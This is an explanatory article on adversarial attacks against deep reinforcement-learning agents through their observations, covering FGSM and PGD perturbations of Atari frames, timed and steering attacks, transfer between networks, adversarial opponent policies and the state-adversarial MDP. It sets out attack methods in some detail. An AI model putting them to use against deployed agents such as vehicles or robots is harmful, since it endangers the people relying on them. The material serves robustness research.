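# Adversarial perturbations of what a deep reinforcement-learning agent observes

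## What does it mean to attack an agent through its observations?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience which actions bring it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, which lets the agent act on raw inputs such as screen images or the joint angles of a robot. The network receives these inputs as a list of numbers, called the observation. An observation perturbation is a change to those numbers that leaves the true state of the environment unaltered. Someone who can make such changes can cause a competent agent to act badly.

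### One turn of the control loop

At each time step, a camera, sensor or game screen turns the environment's state into an observation. The agent uses the observation to choose an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to its next state. The attacker alters only the observation, before it reaches the agent. The agent chooses its action from the altered observation, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state and the agent's action.

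In the Atari game Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth. Suppose an attacker shifts the ball slightly down in the picture that the agent receives. The game still moves the ball according to the real coordinates in its memory, so the agent moves its paddle to the wrong place. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) shows a frame of this kind, with a "fake" ball below the real one. The agent had been about to make a good move, but with the fake ball in view it missed the real one and lost the point.

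Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that an altered observation affects the rest of an episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. For example, if a game-playing agent still moves its paddle up, as it would have without the perturbation, the game continues exactly as before.

The same scheme also describes unintentional sensor errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS position. If the reading differs slightly from the car's true position, a policy that ignores the error may steer into a wall. On this reading, the "attacker" represents the worst error that a sensor of known accuracy could make.

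### States, returns and values

The usual model of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the agent's rule: it maps what the agent sees to an action or to probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward from some time onward, with later rewards discounted:

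$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Experimenters mostly report the undiscounted total reward for an episode. The natural return is what the agent earns when nobody attacks it.

Two functions summarise the future. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Both obey a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can come next:

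$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')]$$

An attacker can use the Q-function to estimate how much a wrong action would hurt the agent at a given moment. In Pong, while the ball is at the far end of the court, all the paddle's moves have nearly the same Q-value, so a wrong one does almost no harm. Just before the ball arrives, one wrong move can lose the point.

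An agent often cannot see the state, although an MDP assumes that it can. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noted that a single Atari screen does not show everything that is going on. A still picture of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models such cases by adding a set of observations and a probability for each observation in each state. The agent must then infer the state from its history. One formal way to do this is to keep a belief state, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a running estimate of how probable each true state is. Mnih and colleagues used a cruder method that works well for Atari. They shrank each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and fed the network the last four frames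 together, for a total of 28,224 numbers per observation.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2020 that an attacker can't be treated as one more source of partial observability, because a POMDP fixes the probabilities of the observations in advance, whereas an attacker picks whichever observation is worst for the agent's current policy. They built a separate model, the state-adversarial MDP. However, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) observed in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that once the attacker's rule is fixed, the agent's problem is a POMDP.

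### DQN and PPO

Many of the agents that researchers attack are trained with one of two algorithms. The first, the deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues, estimates a Q-value for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training uses past experience drawn at random from a memory and moves each estimate towards a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the 2015 version, which was applied to 49 Atari games and added a copy of the network, updated only occasionally, to keep the targets stable between updates.

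Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trains the policy itself. The agent repeatedly runs its current policy for a batch of steps, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those more likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than about 20% from its old value in one round. PPO has since become one of the most popular algorithms that learn from the current policy's own data, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024).

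A perturbation changes a DQN agent's action only if it changes which action has the highest estimated value. A PPO agent that drives motors outputs continuous forces, which an attacker can shift by small amounts.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

The technique came from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a network err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave a fast method for making them, and one of the networks tested misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

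Without a limit the attacker's task would be trivial, since it could show the agent any picture at all. The perturbation set $B(s)$ therefore lists the observations that the attacker may present when the true state is $s$. Usually it is a ball around the true observation, with the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ (epsilon) as its radius:

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

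The subscript stands for the maximum norm, so no single number in the observation may change by more than $\epsilon$. For Atari, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1/255, which is one step of brightness on an 8-bit screen.

Other norms allow other kinds of change. The $\ell_1$ norm limits the sum of all changes and lets the attacker spend it on a few pixels. Huang and colleagues set that sum at $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs. For an Atari agent with $\epsilon = 0.001$ it comes to about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. The fake ball in Pong was an attack of this type. (The letter is overworked in this literature: it also stands for the clipping threshold in PPO and for the share of random moves a DQN agent makes while it learns. Here it always means the attacker's budget.)

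The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the budget in one step. The attacker takes a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse, and computes its gradient with respect to the input, which tells for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. Then it moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

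Here $\eta$ is the perturbation, $x$ the input, $\theta$ the network's weights, $J$ the loss and $y$ the output the attacker wants to change. In image recognition $y$ is the correct label, but an agent's observation has none, so Huang and colleagues used the action the policy already ranked highest.

Such small changes matter because they add up. If the network were a weighted sum of its inputs, changing each of 28,224 inputs by 1/255 in the right direction would move the result as far as turning about 110 pixels of average weight from black to white. Real networks are not linear, but many are close enough to linear over short distances for the attack to work.

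Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead of the single step FGSM takes. If a step leaves the permitted ball, the attacker moves back to the nearest point inside, then recomputes the gradient before the next step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes PGD as more powerful than FGSM. PGD also requires more computation, because it computes a gradient for every step. An agent that withstands FGSM may still be fooled by PGD under the same limit on perturbation size.

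Both methods need gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the agent's network and computes them directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the network but may still know a lot about how it was trained. Huang and colleagues tried two black-box settings. In the first, the attacker knew the training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture, and lacked only the random starting weights. In the second, it did not know the algorithm either. In both, the attacker could train a substitute agent on the same game and use perturbations computed for that agent, because such perturbations tend to fool other networks too.

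White-box and black-box describe what the attacker knows. In both cases, the attacker must also be able to change the agent's input, which is a strong assumption.

### Attacks that change something else

The terms "attacks on agents" and "robust reinforcement learning" also cover several other lines of work, which differ in what the attacker controls. A self-driving car about to change lanes illustrates the differences.

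| Attack | What the attacker controls | The car changing lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation perturbation | The numbers the agent receives | The sensor reading puts a nearby car two metres from its real position |
| Changed dynamics | How the world responds to actions | The tyres grip less than they did in training |
| Changed actions | The command, after the agent has chosen it | The agent asks for a gentle turn and the wheels turn sharply |
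| Poisoned training | Rewards, transitions or data during learning | The car learned in a simulator that rewarded cutting in |
| Opposing agent | Its own behaviour in a shared world | Another driver moves in a way that confuses the car |

The robust Markov decision process models changes in the environment's dynamics. The agent sees the true state, and an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities from a permitted set. This suits uncertainty about physical quantities such as mass or length. Some authors use "robust reinforcement learning" to mean exactly this, which causes confusion, because a policy's ability to cope with a heavier robot is not evidence that it can cope with false sensor readings.

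Attacks on actions resemble attacks on dynamics. To the agent, a command that someone doubles on its way to the motor looks the same as a motor that is twice as strong, so Schott and colleagues classify both as changes to the transition function. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the agent's training, for instance by changing the rewards, as Wu and colleagues describe, and the trained agent then misbehaves on accurate observations. An observation attack, as the term is used here, targets a trained agent whose weights no longer change.

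Attacks by an opposing agent are the hardest to distinguish from attacks on observations, because they also work through what the victim sees. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) objected that an attacker can seldom edit another agent's input. A pedestrian can step into a car's view but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. So they trained opponents that could only move their own bodies, in two-player games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It was trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victim.

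Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner by fixing that part of the observation at a typical starting value. This runner beat the contorted blocker 99% of the time, though it did worse than before against a normal one. The harm had therefore come through the runner's observations, not through physical obstruction. Unusual behavior alone did not explain it either, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. The effect was weaker in a sumo game, where the attacker had to stay upright because falling over loses the match. Unlike an observation perturbation, the blocker's attack changed the actual state of the world, and the runner correctly observed the blocker lying there.

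### Atari games and simulated bodies

Most of the experiments use one of two test beds. The first is a collection of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, which researchers run in an emulator. The agent sees the screen and chooses among 4 to 18 joystick actions. Scores are not comparable between games. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, an ordinary DQN agent scored 34 in Freeway and about 1,300 in BankHeist, and both were good results.

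Pong has the clearest scale. The first player to reach 21 points wins, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from -21 to +21. In the 2013 tests of Mnih and colleagues, random play scored -20.4 on average, a human with about two hours of practice scored -3, and DQN scored 20. An attacked agent that scores -21 has lost every point and done about as badly as random play. Because scores can't go below -21, they can't be used to compare the strength of two attacks that both reach it.

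The second test bed is MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In its standard tasks, the agent must move a simulated body forward, which may be a one-legged Hopper, a two-legged Walker2d, a four-legged Ant or a Humanoid. The agent receives measurements such as joint positions and velocities (17 numbers for Walker2d and 376 for Humanoid) and outputs continuous forces. An attacker falsifies these measurements, and the attack budget applies to their rescaled values. A budget of 0.075 for Hopper therefore cannot be compared with 1/255 for Pong.

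Returns in MuJoCo have no fixed maximum like Pong's 21. Without an attack, the ordinary PPO agents of Zhang and colleagues averaged about 3,170 in Hopper, 4,620 in Walker2d and 5,270 in Humanoid. An agent that falls early collects a small fraction of that, and one that runs the wrong way can have a return far below zero. Training with the same algorithm and settings also produces agents of very different quality, so Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per task for their main PPO comparison. A single attacked agent's return is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its return when it isn't attacked and how much returns vary among other agents trained the same way.

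## How did the first attacks defeat Atari agents?

In 2017 several research groups used methods that fool image classifiers to attack agents that play Atari games. Huang and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments. They trained agents with three algorithms on each of four games, Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and attacked them to see whether the training algorithm affected how easily an agent could be fooled.

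One of the algorithms was DQN, and the other two, TRPO and A3C, train a policy directly. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the forerunner of PPO, limits how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) learns from many copies of the game at once (18 in these experiments) and trains the network to estimate the value function as well as to choose actions. All the agents used the same basic network design. Huang and colleagues trained five agents for each combination of game and algorithm, each from different random weights, and attacked up to three of the best. They averaged each reported score over ten episodes.

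### A loss without a label

Huang and colleagues let the agent's most probable action, $a^*$, stand in for the missing label, on the assumption that a well-trained agent usually prefers the right move. The loss is then $-\log \pi_\theta(a^*|x)$, and the FGSM perturbation becomes

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x [-\log \pi_\theta(a^*|x)])$$

The loss rises as the probability of $a^*$ falls, so the perturbation pushes the agent away from the action it would have taken.

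This works directly for TRPO and A3C, whose networks output probabilities. A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, which amounts to giving that action probability 1 and every other action probability 0. A tiny change to one pixel almost never alters which action ranks highest, so the probabilities stay at 1 and 0, and the gradient is zero for almost every input. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the Q-values into graded probabilities with a softmax:

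$$y_a = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}}$$

For example, if three actions have Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.5, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 40%, 36% and 24%. A pixel change that slightly lowers the top Q-value relative to the others now slightly lowers the top probability, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. The softmax isn't used during play, when the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

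This loss ignores which action the agent takes instead. Kos and Song (2017) found in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* that the six actions in Atari Pong have only three distinct effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or stays still. An attack can therefore switch the agent from one "up" action to the other without changing how the paddle moves. A 2018 attack by Pattanaik and colleagues instead raises the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value, as Korkmaz (2021) describes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*.

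### Three ways to spend the budget

Huang and colleagues compared three limits on the size of the perturbation. They scaled the limits to a common $\epsilon$ using the number of inputs $d$, which is 28,224 for these agents. The limits for $\epsilon = 0.001$ are as follows.

| Norm | Limit | How the attacker spends it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum ($\ell_\infty$) | 0.001 for each value | Moves every value by 0.001, up or down according to the sign of the gradient |
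| Euclidean ($\ell_2$) | $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, or 0.168, for the length of the whole perturbation | Moves each value in proportion to its gradient |
| Sum ($\ell_1$) | $\epsilon d$, or about 28, for all changes added together | Pushes the values with the largest gradients to black or white until the budget runs out |

Agents from all three algorithms lost much of their score in all four games. In many cases the maximum-norm attack with $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the score by half or more. The $\ell_1$ attack, which drew the false ball in Pong, did the most damage for a given $\epsilon$ and needed to change only a few pixels.

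The scaling favours the $\ell_1$ attacker, though. If no value changes by more than 0.001, the changes to all 28,224 values add up to at most about 28. The $\ell_1$ attacker can therefore make every change the maximum-norm attacker can, and many others. So although the result is good evidence that an attacker can do harm by changing a handful of pixels, it only weakly supports the claim that agents are more sensitive to concentrated changes than to spread-out ones.

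*Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) showed a case in which changing a single pixel switched an agent's action from right to left. The attacker had no access to the policy's gradients and could only feed it inputs and observe its outputs.

None of these experiments measured the worst an attacker could do. FGSM sacrifices quality for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. Huang and colleagues knew this and chose it because it needed little computation, so their scores under attack show what a crude method can achieve.

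### Smaller than one step of brightness

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Such an image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart on that scale.

A pixel at level 100, for example, has a value of 0.3922 after rescaling. The attack raises it to 0.3932, which corresponds to level 100.255. Storing the image in 8-bit form again rounds the pixel back to 100, which undoes the attack. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their altered inputs were indistinguishable from the originals in 8-bit form.

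No human looking at the screen could notice a perturbation this small, which makes the attack more alarming in one way. But the attacker has to alter the numbers after the image has become digital and before they reach the network. Changing the game's picture or holding something in front of an 8-bit camera wouldn't work, because an 8-bit image can't record such a small change. Huang and colleagues suggested that someone might confuse a self-driving car by putting paint on a road, but the results at 0.001 can't support that idea. The $\ell_1$ results come closer, since they involve large changes to a few pixels.

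Carefully computed attacks don't always need such fine changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* reports an image classifier that failed when only the lowest-order bit of each pixel changed, and 8-bit storage preserves that change. Some later work on agents has used a budget of one full step, or 1/255. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, uses PGD with this budget as its baseline attack on a PPO agent in Pong.

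An attacker using FGSM may have to choose between a strong attack and one that is hard to see. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that FGSM perturbations left conspicuous noise in Pong and Chopper Command. Shrinking the perturbations made the noise less visible but weakened the attack.

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, also objected to the level of access that Huang and colleagues' attack required. An Atari agent stacks its last four frames, so each frame stays in its input for four decisions in a row. Huang and colleagues computed a new perturbation for the whole stack at every decision. To do that to a running agent, an attacker would have to keep rewriting frames the agent had already stored. Hussenot and colleagues considered this assumption too strong for realistic settings, and their own attack altered only the newest frame.

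### Would random noise do the same?

Kos and Song tested whether these agents fail on any noisy picture. They used an A3C agent that played Pong from frames of 42 by 42 pixels, and added either random noise or an FGSM perturbation to every frame. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference to the score, although noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced it. FGSM succeeded at 0.001, one-twentieth of the noise level that the agent had tolerated.

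Treating the network as linear explains most of this gap. Suppose that all 1,764 pixels in such a frame carry the same weight. An attacker who moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the result by 1,764 times the effect of a single pixel. If each pixel instead moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 42 times the effect of a single pixel, since 42 is the square root of 1,764. The deliberate attack is therefore 42 times as strong as random noise of the same size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had made the same point about classifiers, noting that noise that averages to zero has, on average, no effect along any particular direction.

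(The noise in this experiment did not average to zero. Kos and Song drew it from between 0 and its maximum, so it also brightened the whole picture a little. That should have made it more harmful, if anything.)

Kos and Song also plotted which action the agent chose as they moved the image away from one original frame, with the attack direction on one axis and a random direction on the other. The regions for different actions formed a patchwork, which remained fragmented after they merged actions with identical effects. Retraining on perturbed frames helped the agent withstand FGSM but did not make the patchwork smoother.

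### Attacking a network that the attacker has never seen

The attacks by Huang and colleagues described so far all used the victim's own gradients. For their black-box tests, they computed the perturbation on one agent and applied it to another agent's observations, trying every available pair of good agents for the same game. Perturbations did the most damage when they came from the victim itself, less when they came from an agent trained with the same algorithm from different starting weights, and least when they came from an agent trained with a different algorithm. Even these last perturbations significantly lowered the score in most games, particularly with larger values of $\epsilon$.

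The $\ell_1$ attack was an exception. For most combinations of game and algorithm, it worked almost as well across algorithms as with full access. This may be because a few large changes can look like an object in the game. Any agent that has learned Pong must respond to the ball, so a false ball should mislead any such agent, whatever its weights.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, had found transfer slightly earlier, with DQN agents in a home-made version of Pong. More than 70% of the perturbations they computed for one network also affected another. The two networks had a similar design and had learned from the same stored experience, which makes this an easier case than an attacker would usually face. In this test, they counted changed actions rather than lost points. They were mainly interested in corrupting an agent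 while it was still learning.

Later research extended the finding to newer algorithms. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in strategy games where attacks made for DQN remained substantially effective against PPO.

Korkmaz tested whether a perturbation works only on the screen the attacker computed it for. She computed one perturbation from a random state in one episode and added it unchanged to every observation in another episode. Her measure of damage is 0 when the agent scores as usual and 1 when it scores as badly as an agent that takes the worst action in every state. In Pong, the damage was 1.0 with the fixed perturbation and 0.045 with Gaussian noise of the same size. Perturbations computed in a different game still caused damage of 0.95 in Pong and 0.99 in CrazyClimber.

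Korkmaz concluded that agents pick up fragile visual cues that many Atari games share. Her results support this more strongly for some games than for others. In TimePilot, the perturbation from another game did much less harm (0.31). The results also depended heavily on how the perturbation was computed. The figures above come from a method that concentrates the change in fewer pixels. With another standard method, the damage in CrazyClimber from another game's perturbation fell to 0.04, no more than noise would cause.

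The perturbation may work partly by pushing the agent toward a single action, which is a simpler explanation than shared cues. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the actions that the perturbation changed became the same action, and the agent got stuck in a position from which almost any other move would have freed it. Repeating one action will ruin many games, so a perturbation that causes this doesn't have to be tailored to the image on the screen.

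### Choosing the moment

Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame. This is wasteful because most frames in a game like Pong require no important decision, and it makes the attack easier to detect.

Kos and Song tried attacking only every tenth frame, with $\epsilon = 0.001$, and found it ineffective. They then used the agent's value function to choose which frames to perturb. An A3C network outputs an estimate of future reward alongside its action probabilities, and the attacker can compute this estimate from the unperturbed frame. Kos and Song injected a perturbation only when the estimate exceeded 1.4, reasoning that a high value means the agent is close to scoring. This attack did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, with a similar number of injections per episode (about 120, compared with 125).

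In another test, the attacker computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. An attacker therefore needs to perturb either the right frames or all of them, but does not need to tailor the perturbation to each frame. All of these results come from one game and one algorithm.

A high value is an imperfect guide to when to attack, because a mistake at that moment may not lower the agent's score. In Pong, once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent is certain to score whatever it does in the next few frames. The attacker would do better to attack when one action is much better than another.

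Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built their rule on this idea. Finding the best set of moments exactly is hopeless, because an episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible sets, which for only 100 steps is more than $10^{30}$. They used a shortcut. At each step the attacker runs the agent's network on the true observation and computes the gap between its most and least probable actions:

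$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a|s_t) - \min_a \pi(a|s_t)$$

For a DQN agent, the attacker first converts the Q-values to probabilities with the same softmax as before. If $c(s_t)$ is below a threshold $\beta$, the attacker leaves the observation unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker computes a perturbation that makes the agent prefer the action it had ranked last.

Suppose that as the ball approaches, the agent gives "up" a probability of 90%, "stay" 8% and "down" 2%. The gap between the most and least likely actions is 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker perturbs the observation and tries to make the agent choose "down". While the ball is far away, the probabilities might be 35%, 33% and 32%. The gap is then 0.03, so the attacker waits. Lin and colleagues show two such moments from a real game of Pong. A perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close, made the agent move down instead of up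 and miss the ball. A perturbation at step 25 had no effect on the score.

Lin and colleagues computed the perturbations with a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had developed for image classifiers. It is slower than FGSM and searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. Lin's group stopped the search once no pixel differed from the original by as much as 0.007, or about 1.8 steps of 8-bit brightness.

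They tested the rule on DQN and A3C agents in five games: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pacman, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them. They found this figure by trying a range of values for the threshold $\beta$ and picking out the lowest attack rate that did equal damage. A real attacker would need to do similar trial runs or happen to guess a suitable $\beta$.

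The gap measures how strongly the agent prefers one action, which is only a stand-in for how much reward it would lose by making a mistake. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) criticised the rule for judging each step in isolation and for giving the attacker no direct control over the number of attacks. The rule also requires a list of discrete actions, so it can't be used on a robot that outputs continuous forces. Sun and colleagues planned several steps ahead and needed to attack only two steps in Pong.

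Huang and colleagues found DQN agents easier to fool than TRPO or A3C agents, with Pong among the clearest cases. Lin and colleagues also found DQN easier to fool than A3C in most games, but not in Pong. They suggested that stronger players may be harder to fool, since A3C generally scores higher than DQN on Atari. The experiments can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the quality of the trained agents. Huang and colleagues, for example, trained their TRPO and A3C agents for 200 million steps each, but trained their DQN agents for a fixed two days.

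### Steering the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer an agent to a chosen state after a chosen number of steps $H$, which they called the enchanting attack. This requires a sequence of wrong actions that together lead to that state, so the attacker needs a way to predict where a sequence will lead.

To do this, Lin and colleagues trained a second neural network on recordings of the game to predict the screen that results from the current screen and a sequence of actions. A planner draws 2,000 random action sequences of length $H$, uses the network to predict the final screen for each, and keeps the 400 whose final screens are closest to the target. It then draws the next batch from a probability distribution fitted to those 400. After several rounds, it chooses the best sequence found.

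The attacker then perturbs the observation so that the agent takes the first action in the plan. After the game responds, the attacker discards the rest of the plan and starts again from the new screen. Replanning at every step keeps one failed perturbation or wrong prediction from ruining the whole attempt.

Lin and colleagues generated target screens at random to avoid choosing convenient ones by hand. They paused a game, took $H$ random actions, recorded the resulting screen, and returned to where they had paused. The attack then had to bring the agent to that screen. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, it succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

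The test was somewhat lenient. Lin and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the pixels of the final screen were close enough to those of the target. In a game like Pong, most of the screen never changes and the ball covers only a few pixels, so two screens can count as close even when the ball is in quite different places. An agent that isn't under attack will also end up near some of the targets, especially when $H$ is small, so the success rate means little unless we know how often that happens. The targets were also arbitrary positions rather than disasters. Sun and colleagues doubted that the method would work over long stretches, because it depends on predicting the game accurately and making the agent take the intended action at every step.

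Hussenot and colleagues found a way to steer an agent without predicting the game. For each action, they computed in advance a perturbation designed to make the agent take that action whatever the screen showed, when added to the newest frame. A separate policy, chosen by the attacker, then controls the agent by selecting which perturbation to add at each step. They tested this on DQN agents, using a policy trained with Rainbow, a newer algorithm, as the controller. They picked games in which Rainbow scores higher than DQN, so that successful control would raise the DQN agent's score.

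## What is a state-adversarial Markov decision process, and why can it lack a best policy?

The 2017 experiments did not show how much damage the best possible attack would do, or how an agent should act if it expects one. Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP, in 2020 to study these questions. In this model every fixed policy has a worst possible attack, but there may be no policy that withstands attack better than all others in every state.

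### An MDP with an attacker

An SA-MDP, written $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$, has the states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, plus a function $B$ that assigns each state $s$ a perturbation set $B(s)$. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks one member of this set. In state $s$, the agent sees $\nu(s)$ and chooses its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state $s$.

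Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker is deterministic, stationary and Markovian, meaning that it always presents the same false observation for a given state, never changes its rule, and considers only the current state. FGSM fits this assumption once the agent's weights are fixed, because the same screen then always produces the same perturbation. Kos and Song's attack on every tenth frame does not fit, because it depends on the frame count.

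These restrictions can weaken the attacker only if the agent has a memory. If the agent reacts only to its current observation, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP in which the false observations are its actions. Such an MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

The model also treats every false observation as a state. This is natural for a robot with an inaccurate position sensor, since the robot could be at the reported position. It is less natural for Atari games, because a Pong screen covered in faint noise matches no position in the game. To cover such attacks, $S$ has to include images that the game never produces.

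### The worst case for a fixed policy

Let $\tilde{V}(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ when a fixed policy $\pi$ faces its optimal adversary. It obeys a modified Bellman equation:

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')]$$

The bracket contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, assuming the attack continues. The sum over $s'$ averages this over the states an action can lead to. The sum over $a$ then averages over the actions the agent might take when it sees $\hat{s}$, which is an input only to the policy. The minimum selects the false observation with the lowest average.

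Because the bracketed expression includes future rewards, the worst observation does not have to lower the agent's immediate reward. The attacker may let the agent collect a reward now if that leads to a state where it will lose more later. The FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues did not account for these later effects.

One can solve the equation by guessing a value for every state, computing the right-hand side from these guesses, and repeating with the results. Zhang and colleagues proved that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the correct values from any starting point. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds reduce the largest error to at most 1% of its original size.

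This is practical only for small problems, because each round compares every member of $B(s)$ for every state. If the adversary can change each of the 28,224 values in an Atari screen by at most one brightness step, each value can go up, go down or stay the same, so a single state can have up to $3^{28{,}224}$ false observations. For such environments, researchers approximate the optimal adversary by training an attacker with reinforcement learning.

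### Three states and no best policy

Zhang and colleagues used an environment with three states and two actions to show how the attacker affects the idea of an optimal policy. Action A1 keeps the agent where it is, and A2 moves it around a circle.

| True state | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Stay, reward 0 | Go to S2, reward 1 |
| S2 | Stay, reward 1 | Go to S3, reward 0 |
| S3 | Stay, reward 1 | Go to S1, reward 0 |

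(The transition table printed in their appendix contradicts the text around it. The rules above reproduce the values in the text.)

Without an attacker, the agent should leave S1 with A2 and then stay in S2 with A1. If it starts in S2 or S3, it should stay there. It earns 1 at every step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ its return from any start is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

Now suppose the attacker can show the agent any of the three states at any time. When the agent is in S1, the attacker shows S2, so the agent takes A1, stays in S1 and gets no reward. When the agent is in S2 or S3, the attacker shows S1, so the agent takes A2 and moves on without a reward. The return falls from 100 to 0 in every state.

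An agent that ignores its observations and flips a fair coin would do better. It earns a reward half the time, so its return is 50 from every state. The attacker can't reduce this, because the agent behaves the same way whatever it sees.

Six of the eight deterministic policies use A1 for some observations and A2 for others. The attacker can always trigger the wrong action in these policies, so all six earn 0. Each of the other two takes the same action whatever it observes. An agent that always takes A1 earns 0 if it starts in S1 and 100 if it starts in another state. An agent that always takes A2 goes round the circle and earns 1 on every third step, which comes to about 33 from any starting state.

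| Policy under its worst attack | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy of the ordinary MDP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always A2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| A1 with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A1 with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

In an ordinary MDP, for any randomized policy, some deterministic policy does at least as well in every state. That isn't true here, because "always A1" does better than the fair coin from S2 and S3 but worse from S1, and the other deterministic policies do worse than the fair coin from every state.

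Even if policies can act randomly, none that reacts only to the current observation is best in all three states. A best policy would have to earn 100 in S2, as "always A1" does, so it would have to take A1 with certainty at every step there. The attacker can show any observation in S2, so the policy must take A1 under all three observations. But then it stays in S1 forever and earns 0 from there, when a coin flip would have earned 50.

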